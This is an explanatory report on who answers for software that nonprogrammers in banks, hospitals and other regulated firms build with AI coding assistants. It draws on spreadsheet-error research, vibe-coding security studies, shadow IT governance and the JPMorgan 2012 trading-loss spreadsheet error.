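# Accountability for software that nonprogrammers in regulated firms build with AI assistants

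## What nonprogrammers now build, and what it means to answer for it

An AI coding assistant writes, runs and changes software in response to instructions in ordinary language. Anthropic's Claude Code works from the user's own computer, while Lovable and Replit run in a web browser and also host the finished application. Programmers adopted these assistants first, but since 2025 people with no engineering training have also used them to build working software for their jobs. Many of these people work in regulated firms, which are organisations that operate under a supervisor's licence or rules, such as banks, insurers, investment advisers, drug makers and hospitals. The tools they build often work with legally regulated data, such as customer financial records, patient records and drug production records.

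When a bank's own engineers build software, the bank can normally name the people who specified, tested and released it. An employee who makes a tool in an afternoon may do all three without being able to read the code. If the tool loses money, exposes records or hides a crime, it is not obvious who has to answer for it.

The practice is already common in some places. Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026) reports that about half of the 700 employees at Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's $2.1 trillion sovereign wealth fund, code their own AI tools with Anthropic's Claude, though the figure does not separate programmers from everyone else. Staff mostly use the tools to gather information, for instance to watch the 7,000 companies in the portfolio for financial risk or to rehearse a contract negotiation (Cyprus Mail, 2026). At Goldman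 Sachs, traders used coding assistants to monitor clients' trading flows until the bank withdrew the tools, according to Cornelißen's *Goldman Sachs* (2026). When the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut 14% of its staff in May 2026, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "nontechnical teams are now shipping production code", meaning code that the firm's live systems run on. PYMNTS's *Vibe Coding Breaks Into Banking Before Regulators Can React* quotes the remark. Armstrong was defending the layoffs and had reason to play up those teams' work.

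This way of working is usually called vibe coding. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 for programming in which the programmer accepts the AI's code with little inspection. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) note in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* that many people now apply it to any software development through conversation with an AI. The older, narrower sense is more useful for questions of accountability, so here vibe coding means describing what is wanted and accepting the code with little or no reading of it. An employee without engineering training who makes a tool this way is its builder.

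### From a request to a tool in daily use

Some of these tools are tiny. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculator for eye clinics. Patients who need regular eye injections return every 4 to 16 weeks. The doctor adjusts the interval according to the state of the eye, and appointments slip, so someone often has to count weeks on a calendar. A clinician described a page with two date fields to a browser-based assistant and had a working calculator in under fifteen minutes. It saves about 30 seconds per patient. Only that clinician uses it, and he or she checked the code and the results by hand.

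*AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* (Wang, Beaudry and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how a physicist with no experience of web development used Claude Code to replace an obsolete inventory program at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Brachytherapy treats tumours with radioactive sources, or seeds, placed inside the body, and the hospital must track every batch from delivery to implantation or disposal. The physicist typed about 115 prompts and wrote no code. The project took about 13 hours of active work over nine days, and the subscription cost $20 a month.

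The physics team drew up eight requirements, and the physicist described the main features to the assistant in one long prompt. A basic prototype was running about 15 minutes later. The physicist then added one feature at a time, without needing to read source code. For each feature, the assistant first wrote a plan in plain language, which the physicist corrected and approved on clinical grounds.

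The assistant then chose the programming languages, wrote the files and installed any other software the code needed while the physicist looked on. The physicist tested each feature as a member of the clinic would and pasted any error messages back into the conversation. Sometimes a new feature broke an old one. The assistant could usually fix the problem in a single round, but in rare cases the physicist went back to an earlier version saved in Git, a program that stores successive versions of a codebase.

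The application also uses live data from Aria, the department's commercial treatment-record system. It displays open seed orders beside the inventory, so staff can match seeds to a patient's treatment plan without opening Aria separately. This removes a tedious step and a source of copying errors, but a fault in the display could now mislead someone about a patient's order.

Finally, five members of the group rated the new application at a median of 95 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, against 32.5 for the old one. Wang and colleagues then asked team members with minimal coding experience to change the program through Claude Code, without the physicist's help. They made four changes, each with one or two prompts and in less than ten minutes. One change replaced the radioactive decay equation, which the program uses to calculate a seed's remaining strength. It took a single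 prompt, and the person who gave it did not need to understand the code.

The seed inventory program met all eight requirements. Code for tools of this size now usually does what the builder asked, even when the builder could not have written a line of it. But the program did not go through engineering review, in which a qualified person other than the builder examines and tests a tool before anyone uses it. No outside software engineer read the code, nobody wrote automated tests, and part of the testing took place during clinical use. Wang and colleagues consider the program's long-term correctness and security unestablished, and they decline to extend their conclusion to software that calculates radiation doses.

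### How this differs from an engineer's work and from a spreadsheet

An engineer using the same assistant can open the files and read them, but Jha and colleagues point out that users with little programming knowledge may struggle to find the weaknesses in what they have made. The programmer Simon Willison has proposed that nobody should ship code for real use that they could not explain to someone else, and *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on health informatics, takes up this rule. The seed inventory fails that test. Its maker knew the clinical task better than most engineers ever would, had approved every plan, and had watched the program behave correctly in the cases that came to mind, but reading the code is a way to find out how the program handles other cases.

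Engineers in large firms also tend to work under segregation of duties, the rule that the person who makes a change may not approve it, so a colleague reviews each change before it reaches live systems. An engineer who lets an assistant run unattended and accepts the result without reading it gives up much of this protection, which depends on someone who can read the code actually reading it, whatever the builder's job title.

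The comparison with spreadsheets is harder because business staff have made their own software for decades. End-user computing (EUC) is firms' term for the spreadsheets, scripts and small applications that business staff make and run themselves. Shadow IT is any system that the IT department neither knows about nor has approved. A spreadsheet on the firm's official register is EUC but not shadow IT, and an AI-built tool can be either or both. Software that few people understand is not new either. Coalition Greenwich, a research firm that follows financial markets, recalls trading desks that depended on spreadsheets only one trader understood, with bad consequences when the file broke or the trader left.

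Still, that trader had typed the formulas and could click on a cell to see what it did. Someone who builds a tool with an AI assistant has often never seen its code. The tool can also do more than an ordinary spreadsheet, which calculates inside its own file and generally took some programming to extend. A builder can now ask for a program that queries a database, sends messages or changes records, and the assistant can carry out such actions while it works. Jha and colleagues divide the uses of coding assistants into six levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 5, and mark two of them as turning points for security. At level 3, the assistant runs commands and connects to outside services, and a person approves each command or only the risky ones. At level 4, the person judges only the finished result, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anybody has checked it. Approval at level 3 may also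 offer little protection if the builder cannot tell what a command does.

William Trout of the research firm Datos Insights told Financial Planning, in *How vibe coding is filling the white spaces in advisor tech stacks*, that AI-built tools are "arguably easier to audit and deprecate than a 15-tab Excel model". The seed inventory partly supports this view, since only the original author could effectively alter the old program, while any colleague with the assistant can alter the new one. But AI-built tools also change much faster. A formula that staff relied on in the morning may be different by the afternoon, and the person who changed it may not know what else changed.

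So much depends on the audit trail, a time-stamped record from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what, to which data, with which version of a tool. The seed inventory logs every entry, change and deletion with the user's name and the time, and Git stores the versions of the code. Together, these records nearly amount to an audit trail. They exist because the physics team made logging one of its eight requirements and the physicist used version control, but a builder who has never heard of logging or version control may not ask for them.

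### An analyst and a list of alerts

In an invented but ordinary case, an anti-money-laundering analyst works at a US bank with $40 billion in assets. The bank's monitoring software raises an alert whenever a customer's transactions fit a suspicious pattern, and analysts investigate each alert to decide whether the bank should report it to the authorities. Most investigations find nothing to report. In PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, Madhu Nadig, a co-founder of the compliance-software company Flagright, says that alert volumes are growing faster than teams can handle and that a significant portion of alerts turn out to be nothing. Nadig has a commercial interest in describing the problem this way, but it explains why an analyst would want a remedy.

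The analyst asks an AI coding assistant for a script that ranks the open alerts from most to least suspicious. The request is ordinary. The consultancy BCG describes a similar tool in corporate accounting, which an analyst can build to pull transactions from several ledgers and list the mismatches in order of importance. The assistant writes a script that scores each alert by the amount, the countries involved and the customer's history. The analyst tries it on last month's alerts, and the top of the list looks right.

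Next the analyst lets the script read the live alert database under the analyst's own login, so a fresh list appears every morning. Colleagues want it too, and a copy goes onto the team's shared drive. A few weeks later one of them finds the top of the list crowded with car dealers and asks an AI assistant to move those alerts down, which takes five minutes. The script only puts alerts in order and doesn't close any. No engineer has looked at any version of it, and the IT department doesn't know it exists.

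Suppose one customer's alerts arrive with the country field blank, and the script counts a blank as no risk. The script doesn't crash, and it lists every alert, but it puts this customer's at the bottom, where the team never gets to them. The customer goes on laundering money for months, and the bank reports it far too late.

Ong and colleagues offer clinicians a scheme for deciding when a tool like this one needs oversight from people other than its builder. For a personal tool without patient data, the builder's testing and basic notes are enough. Once a department shares the tool, a second person should review its logic, a named individual should be responsible for maintaining it, and the IT or information governance team should know about it. If it handles identifiable data, faces patients or can directly influence clinical decisions, the institution should formally validate and review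 it before use. One of their examples is moving between these tiers. The "Cataract Calendar" from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which turns a surgery date and a few other details into a printable schedule of eyedrops, started as a prototype and is heading for use by patients. The scheme isn't binding on a bank, but by analogy the analyst's script entered the strictest tier on the day it first read live customer records, without any visible sign of the change.

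### Four questions of accountability

*You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (2026), a paper on who controls software in the age of AI, argues that the problem is less incorrect code than software "whose accountability is difficult to trace". Tracing it is difficult partly because "accountability" covers several things. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) finds earlier research split between AI suppliers' contracts, roles inside the organisation that uses their products, and regulation. Under each, a different party may be accountable for the same failure. It is clearer to ask separately who can explain the tool, who approved it, who must repair it, and who pays or is punished.

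Explaining the script means showing a bank supervisor what it does, why it put a particular alert last and which version was running that day. The analyst can say what they asked the assistant for. An assistant can also describe the code, often correctly, but the analyst has no independent way to check the description. If nobody kept a copy of the script that ran in March, nobody can reconstruct it from a description of today's version.

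Approving an AI assistant for use does not approve each tool that employees later build with it. At the Swiss bank Pictet, the risk, information security and data protection teams worked closely on getting Claude approved before the bank rolled it out, according to Anthropic's *Pictet turns weeks of work into hours with Claude Code*, a supplier's account of its own customer. Such an approval covers where data may go and who may have access. The analyst's manager liked the morning list, but that was not approval of the script either. More formal duties may apply if the script counts as a model, which in bank supervision means a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, though the exact definition differs between regulators. Under model risk management, banks keep an inventory of their models and validate, monitor and govern them.

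Repairs are now easy to make, but it is hard to assign responsibility for them. Any of the analyst's colleagues could fix the blank-country fault in minutes once they knew of it, but none of them has a duty to look for it, and the analyst may have changed jobs. The colleagues could also lose the ability to fix it, since this kind of maintenance depends, as Wang and colleagues warn, on continued affordable access to a capable assistant.

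Those who might have to pay include the analyst, the manager, the bank and the assistant's supplier. An article from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, encourages compliance staff to build tools with confidence because, as "the accountable human", they "stand over the quality". That would make the builder the answer to both the first question and the last. This ideal of professional responsibility is attractive and suits a tool whose results the professional can check one by one, but it fits the script badly. The harm came from rankings that nobody looked at, so the analyst cannot vouch for them, and no analyst's salary would cover a bank's penalty.

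An accountability gap exists when a failure causes harm and nobody can both explain it and be made to bear its consequences. A fine alone does not close the gap, because the bank may pay in full while nobody there can reconstruct what went wrong. Dismissing the analyst would not close it either if the analyst never knew how the script treated a blank field. Approval and repair matter because a firm can decide who is responsible for them before anything fails. A reviewer who has examined the script and a maintainer whose job includes looking after it could both explain it, and the bank could hold them accountable for their work. Finding such people for one script is not hard, but PYMNTS raises the prospect of hundreds of employees each building their own semi-autonomous tools, with undocumented dependencies and unclear ownership. A bank in that position would first have to find out which tools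 it has.

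## Research on software that staff build outside the IT department

Long before AI coding assistants existed, researchers studied the software that office workers made for themselves, mostly in spreadsheets. Their work is still relevant because people still make tools for work that nobody else checks, although the findings don't transfer directly to vibe coding.

### Spreadsheet errors before AI

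Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii ran some of the main experiments on spreadsheet errors and collected the results of many others. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) combined evidence from field audits and laboratory experiments. In field audits, inspectors check spreadsheets that organisations use. In laboratory experiments, participants build a spreadsheet from a written problem with a known answer, so the experimenter can find every error.

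Field audits from 1997 onwards generally used better methods than earlier ones and found errors in 91% of 54 spreadsheets. Two accounting firms, Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG, audited most of the 54 and counted only substantial errors. The 91% may not be typical, because clients may send auditors the spreadsheets they are worried about. When the earlier audits are included, the total is seven audits, which found errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets. That figure is misleadingly low, because 273 of the spreadsheets came from a single 1992 audit that reported an error only if it was large enough to justify a demand for more tax.

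In the experiments, 998 people built 1,170 spreadsheets, and 51% of the spreadsheets contained errors even though most had only 25 to 50 cells. Experience made surprisingly little difference. Panko and a colleague gave the same simple task to undergraduates, business students with little experience and business students with at least 250 hours of experience, and the shares with errors were 35%, 35% and 24%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Working together helped more in one experiment, where 86% of people working alone made an error, compared with 27% of groups of three. In an earlier experiment, groups of four did only modestly better than individuals.

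*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) put the average error rate at 3.9% of cells, based on 14 experiments with 967 people working alone. Professional programmers do not do much better on a first attempt. In four large collections of code inspections from industry, between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines contained an error. But programmers expect errors and look for them, while organisations have rarely tested spreadsheets. By Panko's earlier account, about a third of software development effort went into formal testing, which left errors in 0.1% to 0.3% of lines.

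### What small error rates add up to

An error rate of 1% sounds harmless, but a tool has many places to go wrong. Suppose each cell has a probability p of containing an error, and an error in one cell makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Each cell is then correct with probability 1 − p, and all n cells are correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is what remains:

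1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, the formula gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) applies it to real spreadsheets and gets probabilities of 78% to 97%. The table below uses error rates of 0.4% (from an audit of tax spreadsheets in 2000), 1%, and 3.9% (the laboratory average).

| Error rate per cell | 25 cells | 100 cells | 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 10% | 33% | 98% |
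| 1% | 22% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The formula fits the small laboratory spreadsheets fairly well. In the experiment where 86% of individuals made an error, the error rate per cell was 4.6%. Those two figures fit the formula if the spreadsheet had about 42 cells, which is within the usual range for such experiments.

The assumption that cell errors are independent fits large working spreadsheets less well, because staff often write a formula once and copy it down a column, so a mistake in it appears in every row. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports that each mistake affected about ten cells on average in an audit of 50 working spreadsheets. If 100 cells consist of ten formulas, each copied ten times, and each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, compared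 with 63% for 100 independent cells. For this reason, *Correctness is not enough* counts only unique formulas, and Panko counts a copied error once.

Error rates also vary between builders. If half the builders made no mistakes and the other half got 2% of cells wrong, the average error rate would still be 1%, but only 43% of 100-cell spreadsheets would contain an error.

After their audit of 50 spreadsheets, Powell, Lawson and Baker collected evidence that real builders do differ in this way. For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2007), they examined 25 spreadsheets from volunteers in five organisations. Two researchers independently audited each one, then reviewed every suspected error with the person who had built it. Nine of the 25 had no errors. The earlier audit had found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells. If errors were independent and occurred at the lower rate,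 only about three of 25 spreadsheets would be clean, even if each had just 250 formulas. The volunteers chose recent spreadsheets that they understood well, and the auditors may have missed some errors, but the gap is large. All five spreadsheets from one small consulting company were clean, while two from another organisation had 22 and 44 errors.

The formula also counts a misplaced digit in an unused cell the same as a ruinous mistake in the final total. Powell and colleagues corrected each of the 117 errors they had confirmed and measured the effect. In 47 cases, the correction changed nothing, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell happened to hold the right number. Most of the other corrections changed a figure by less than 10%, but the largest changed one by more than $100 million. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) likewise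 notes that audits find significant errors in a great many spreadsheets but "show stopper" errors in only about 5%. The spreadsheets behind JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss are a well-known example of the damage these rare errors can do.

Powell and colleagues saw no sign that people took more care over the spreadsheets that mattered most. One of the best in their sample scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where a mistake would have put somebody on two shifts in a row. The worst included spreadsheets, hard to understand and full of errors, that a major financial firm used to calculate tax liabilities in the billions. This is an impression from 25 cases, since the researchers did not measure risk, but it is a reason to doubt that a firm can leave the care of its important tools to the people who build them.

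### Why builders trust what they have made

The builders in these studies underestimated how likely they were to make errors. In one of Panko's experiments, participants estimated the chance that they had made an error in the spreadsheet they had just built. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% had made one. When Panko told the class this and asked who thought they were among the 14% who had made no error, well over half raised their hands.

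People also do not reliably find their errors by looking again. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, people who inspected a spreadsheet found 60% of the errors on average. Omissions were especially hard to spot. An omission leaves no faulty formula to notice. The blank-country fault in the invented alert-ranking script was also an omission. Its builder had checked only that the top of the list looked right, and many people test spreadsheets the same way. Panko calls this a "whiskey cure" because, like whiskey for a cold, it is popular but does not work.

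Ko, Abraham and colleagues (2011), in *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, reviewed research on people who program in support of another job, including accountants, teachers and scientists. They cite a projection that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people who used spreadsheets and databases at work. They distinguish end-user programmers, who write programs for their own tasks, from professionals, who write programs for other people to use. The distinction depends on purpose rather than skill, so even an experienced engineer is an end-user programmer while writing a quick script for private use.

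By this definition, a builder's activity changes when they decide to share a tool, since other people will use it in ways the builder never tried. But a tool can spread without the builder's involvement or knowledge. Ko and colleagues found that programs their builders considered disposable often stayed in use for a long time, and that coworkers copied them for purposes the builder had not intended. If the builder later fixes a fault in the original, the copies still have it.

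Ko and colleagues report that end-user programmers were wrong in 5% to 23% of their judgements about whether a spreadsheet value was correct. They accepted wrong values much more often than they rejected right ones. People became more overconfident when they saw results immediately with no indication of whether the results were right. An AI assistant that produces a polished working screen within minutes may well have the same effect, though those experiments involved spreadsheets.

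Researchers in this field have mostly built checks into the tools that accountants and other staff already use, rather than trying to turn these staff into software engineers. For example, one spreadsheet marks each value that nobody has confirmed and shows which test would be most useful next. The researchers reason that people whose main job is not programming will not set aside time for a separate testing phase.

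### People who build with AI

Studies of vibe coding suggest that many people still skip testing, though the evidence is weaker than it is for spreadsheets. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) reviewed 101 blog posts, forum discussions, articles and similar sources. They extracted 518 passages in which someone described why they vibe coded, what it was like, how good the code seemed or how they checked it. They call these passages firsthand accounts, although some are a reporter's remarks about other people.

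Of the 132 passages about checking, 36% described accepting the code without testing or review, another 18% described simply trusting it, and 10% described asking the AI to check its own work. In 29%, people tested or edited the code themselves. Of the 114 passages about quality, 68% described the code as fast but flawed and 3% described it as clean. Fawzy and colleagues are most worried about people who can build a product but cannot debug it.

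These percentages are shares of passages, not of people, and one article could supply several passages. The selection also favoured careless work, because sources had to show behaviour such as using AI code as is or doing little or no testing, and the reviewers excluded experienced developers who checked everything carefully. The review therefore describes how people skip checks but can't show how many do. It also mixes professionals with people who have never programmed.

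*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) is a broader review. It first appeared in July 2026, and the revised version covers 266 sources up to 9 September, 76 of them peer-reviewed. Most comparable sources report that vibe coding speeds up work in the short term and makes software harder to maintain in the long term. The reviewers call the evidence for both effects weak because some sources report the opposite. Of the 146 sources that deal directly with people who vibe code, only 54 are empirical studies. Many of the rest are experience reports and opinion pieces.

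A few studies look at people who more closely resemble the builder in a regulated firm. Fawzy and colleagues describe a study by Feldman and Anderson in which people with no formal programming training could produce basic programs with AI, but had trouble explaining what they wanted and checking whether the code was correct. Fawzy and colleagues also cite a study in which students in an introductory computer science course succeeded in only 32.5% of tasks that tested whether they understood AI-generated code.

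Assistants have improved a great deal, as the seed inventory at Memorial Sloan Kettering shows, but the difficulty of checking their work is harder to remove because it depends on what the person knows. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) summarises an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which people who used coding agents got further with a first task but understood the code less well. When they later had to extend the program without the agent, they lost most of their advantage. The clinic staff had the assistant's help when they changed the seed inventory in minutes. A builder who has to explain a tool to a supervisor, or fix it while the assistant is down, is more like Balepur's participants.

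Overconfidence may also carry over to software built with AI assistants. In a randomised trial published in 2023, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet rated it as more secure, according to *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026). *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that this result partly conflicts with another early user study. The trial is a reason to distrust builders' own ratings of their software, but it used assistants that are now several generations old, so it provides little evidence about how secure the code of today's assistants is.

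For *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 designers, engineers, product managers and others in May and June 2025. Participants tended to connect ownership with deciding what the software should do, not with writing the code. By that standard, the analyst would own the alert-ranking script. But most of the participants work on software products for a living, and the study found trust and responsibility unevenly spread within teams. A compliance department with no engineers could be quite different.

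### Security flaws in the code itself

An early study of GitHub Copilot found that about 40% of the code it generated was vulnerable. This figure is widely repeated, but it is now out of date and was never an estimate for ordinary code, because the researchers deliberately chose situations where security mattered. More recent measurements suggest that how people work with an assistant makes a large difference to how secure the code is.

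*SWE-chat* (2026) examines real users' sessions with coding agents and scans the code for security vulnerabilities before and after each commit (a saved batch of changes). Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written by people alone and 0.15 for those written by people and agents together. If each line had the same independent chance of introducing a vulnerability, as the formula for spreadsheet cells assumes for errors, a 2,000-line vibe-coded tool would have a 61% chance of at least one vulnerability, compared with 21% for a tool of the same length written by people alone.

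The same caveat about independence applies, and some of the scanners' warnings are false alarms. Users also chose when to vibe code, and may have done so on projects where they cared less about security. Still, commits that people and agents wrote together were almost as clean as those by people alone, as one would expect if much of the extra risk came from nobody reading the code.

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes experiments in which agents wrote utility programs under a programmer's direction, following good practice in design, coding and testing. The researchers then ran the programs on random input, a method called fuzz testing. The AI-written programs failed less often than established versions written by people, so current assistants can write very robust code when someone competent directs them. However, fuzz testing mainly finds crashes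 and hangs. It is poorly suited to finding errors like the one in the alert-ranking script, which put a money launderer at the bottom of the list without crashing or hanging.

Builders without that competence rely on the assistant to consider security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on 450 tasks in which the user states what the software should do and the agent has to recognise the security risk on its own. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examines whether better models, better prompts or additional checks can remove the flaws that agents introduce. Each approach helped to some degree, but none of the eight configurations removed every flaw, and 35 flaws appeared in at least three configurations.

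The additional checks worked well when the agent had applied a protection in one part of a program but not in another, cutting the rate from 13.3% to 3.3%. They made no difference when the agent had deferred a security task and never returned to it, and the rate there stayed at 28.6%. Agents often identified a risk but still failed to write code that dealt with it. A simple change to the prompt, asking for production-ready software, was among the most effective measures, but a builder has to know to ask for this and has no easy way to tell whether the agent has done it.

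AI-built tools also pose a different firm-wide risk from spreadsheets because their flaws recur. Employees who type their own formulas tend to make different mistakes, but if they all use the same assistant, many of their tools may share the same weakness. An attacker who finds it in one tool can try it on the rest. The firm can also search for a shared weakness automatically, provided it knows where the tools are.

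### Tools that the IT department cannot see

Before AI assistants, research on shadow IT covered everything from private spreadsheets to cloud services that departments bought on their own. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews 107 studies published from 2000 to 2018 and distinguishes shadow IT from business-managed IT, which staff run openly and in agreement with the IT department. Shadow IT can become business-managed IT once the IT department discovers it.

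The table below lists the themes that the studies mention most often. Each percentage is the share of studies that mention the theme, not a measure of how common it is in firms.

| | Themes, with the share of the 107 studies that mention them |
|---|---|
| Causes | Official systems that fall short (41%); poor understanding between the IT department and other staff (41%); employees' ambition and their colleagues' example (30%); a slow IT department (21%); technology that is easier to use (21%) |
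| Benefits | Productivity (33%); innovation (25%); agility (16%); satisfied users and customers (11%) |
| Harms | Weak security and privacy (33%); poor integration and inconsistent data (28%); duplication and inefficiency (26%); loss of control (22%); dependence on one or a few employees (15%) |
| Governance | Policies (27%); monitoring (22%); sorting tools by importance or risk (22%); sharing responsibility between IT and business staff (21%); training (11%) |

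Most of the reasons staff build their own software lie in the firm's systems and IT department. An analyst who waits months for a small change to the monitoring software has a good reason to build something. That reason remains, and the analyst can now build it with an AI assistant. In 2019, the analyst would usually have needed some technical skill or a product that already did the job.

Klotz and colleagues also describe what a firm can do once it knows about a tool. The firm assesses how critical and how well made the tool is, then decides whether to shut it down and, if not, who will look after it. The IT department can take over a critical tool, while the business unit can keep a small one. They can also split the work, with IT providing the platform and managing security while business staff define what the tool should do and design it. These choices assign the duties of approval and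 repair that the alert-ranking script lacked, but a firm can make them only for tools it has found.

The number of such tools is uncertain. The figure people cite comes from Retool (2026), a company that sells a platform for building internal software. In late 2025 it surveyed 817 people, whom it describes as "Retool customers and builders". Of these respondents, 60% had built software outside IT oversight in the past year, and 25% did so frequently. Retool has an interest in this result because it offers its platform as the safe alternative.

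*The build vs. buy shift*, McKeon's fuller account for the company, shows that the respondents were very different from the staff of a typical bank or hospital. Software engineers and developers made up 36% of them, and people in finance roles only 4%, or about 33 respondents. About 64% were senior managers or above. Of the 488 respondents who had gone around IT, 31% said they could build faster than IT, 25% said existing products did not meet their needs, and 18% said IT's process was too slow. These reasons are similar to the causes found in the older research.

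The survey cannot show what share of all employees build tools in secret, because it recruited people who already build things. It does not separate engineers from nonprogrammers on this question, or regulated firms from others. The 60% also includes workflows and automations of any kind, whether or not AI wrote them. McKeon adds that 44% of respondents said they test AI-generated code thoroughly and only 8% said they use it unchanged, which sounds much better than what Fawzy and colleagues' review found. But these figures are self-reported, and Panko's students were just as confident.

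### Whether to ban the tools or let them into the open

Researchers disagree about how firms should respond to shadow IT. Those who treat it as a hazard argue that a firm can't carry out its usual risk assessments on tools it doesn't know exist. They warn that the firm may unknowingly break privacy law, that someone may use a tool to commit fraud, and that work may stop when the tool's maker leaves. Those who see shadow IT as useful innovation answer that staff know their own work best. Klotz and colleagues cite evidence that people perform better with tools they built themselves than with tools built by others. They give the example of an unofficial web platform for construction drawings and orders that supported a company's sales staff and engineers.

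IT managers and business managers disagree about this software partly because they see different effects of it. In one set of interviews that Klotz and colleagues describe, all ten IT managers raised security threats, but only four of ten business managers were concerned about them. Business managers see the hours the software saves every week. Security failures are rare and may harm customers or another department, so a business unit can be right that it benefits from the software even when the firm as a whole loses.

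*Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a review of 67 studies, describes a shift from trying to eliminate shadow IT to managing and using it. Klotz and colleagues consider a complete ban unreasonable because it would discourage staff from innovating, and they note that employees can get around technical monitoring. However, they say a strict ban may be more reasonable for critical processes and highly regulated businesses. They cite only three works for each position on bans, so neither is well established.

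The claim that bans lead staff to hide their tools is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. One study in the review found that 80% of employees who broke IT standards did not know they were breaking them. If that is typical, many people aren't hiding anything, and a ban they have never heard of won't stop them or make them more secretive. Better official software may not stop them either, since another study found that employees who used shadow systems thought the official one was just as useful as other employees did.

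In *Security Governance at the Speed of Vibe Coding*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser argues that firms should not rely on prior approval, because approval gates fail when people outside engineering build apps outside the usual workflows, and engineers have limited time to review what everyone else makes. Zeltser recommends that firms find these tools automatically, scan their code without waiting for the builder to ask, and give each tool access only to the data it needs. An inventory would record who built each tool and flag the tool for review when that person changes jobs. Builders would still need help from security or IT specialists with tools that handle sensitive data. Zeltser bases the argument on how security teams adapted to cloud software and rapid software releases, not on measurements of vibe-coded tools.

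Zeltser's proposal suggests that banning and permitting such software are less different than they look, because the bank has to be able to detect the alert-ranking script either way. Even if the bank allows scripts that staff register, some people will forget or not bother to register them. The policies differ more in what happens when the analyst discovers the blank-country fault. Under a ban, reporting the fault means admitting to breaking the rules, so the analyst has a reason to fix it quietly and not mention the alerts that the team missed. With a register, the analyst can report it as an ordinary defect, and the bank can go back through those alerts. The bank also takes on an obligation, since it can hardly claim later that it did not know about a tool it had registered.

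## The JPMorgan trading loss of 2012 and its spreadsheets

The spreadsheets that understated JPMorgan Chase's trading risk in early 2012 were end-user computing but not shadow IT. A specialist had built them openly, and the bank's own reviewers had approved them. The case is an unusually well-documented precedent because two inquiries examined the bank's records. A management task force at the bank reported in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that March.

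The loss arose in the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare cash. Its London traders held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One trader, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale because his positions were so large. The bank lost more than $6.2 billion on them in the first nine months of 2012, according to Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses*.

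### How the bank built and approved the model

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period in ordinary markets. JPMorgan calculated it for one day at 95% confidence, so losses should have exceeded it on about one trading day in twenty.

The investment office's traders thought their VaR model was too cautious, and one of them told a colleague to develop a new one. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes the task force's description of this colleague as a "London-based quantitative expert, mathematician and model developer". The modeller was far better qualified than the builders in earlier sections, but had never developed a VaR model and had asked for more support than the bank provided. The finished model ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand.

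In January 2012, the investment office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. Senior managers, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary limit of $140 million while the office waited for the new model. On 23 January, the modeller's supervisor, a trader, wrote in an email that the modeller should "keep the pressure" on the reviewers. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes part of this email from the task force's report.

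The reviewers belonged to the bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the investment office. They noticed the copying and pasting and called the process "error prone", but approved the model at the end of January on the understanding that the investment office would automate the calculation, and nobody checked whether it did. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of the pressure, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the model's practical flaws.

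The investment office's VaR fell at once from $132 million to $66 million, and the bank was back within its limit. Over the first quarter, the face value of the credit portfolio tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion.

### The error in the formula

To estimate how much the portfolio might lose, the model needed to know how much certain market rates moved from day to day. These included hazard rates, which express how likely a company is to default at a given time. The modeller meant to measure each move as a share of the average of the old and new rates:

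(new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

The spreadsheet divided by their sum instead:

(new − old) ÷ (new + old)

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the difference is 10 and the average is 105, so the correct result is 10 ÷ 105, or about 9.5%. The spreadsheet divided by the sum instead of the average, which gives 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every move. It therefore also halved the volatility, which measures how widely the moves spread around their average.

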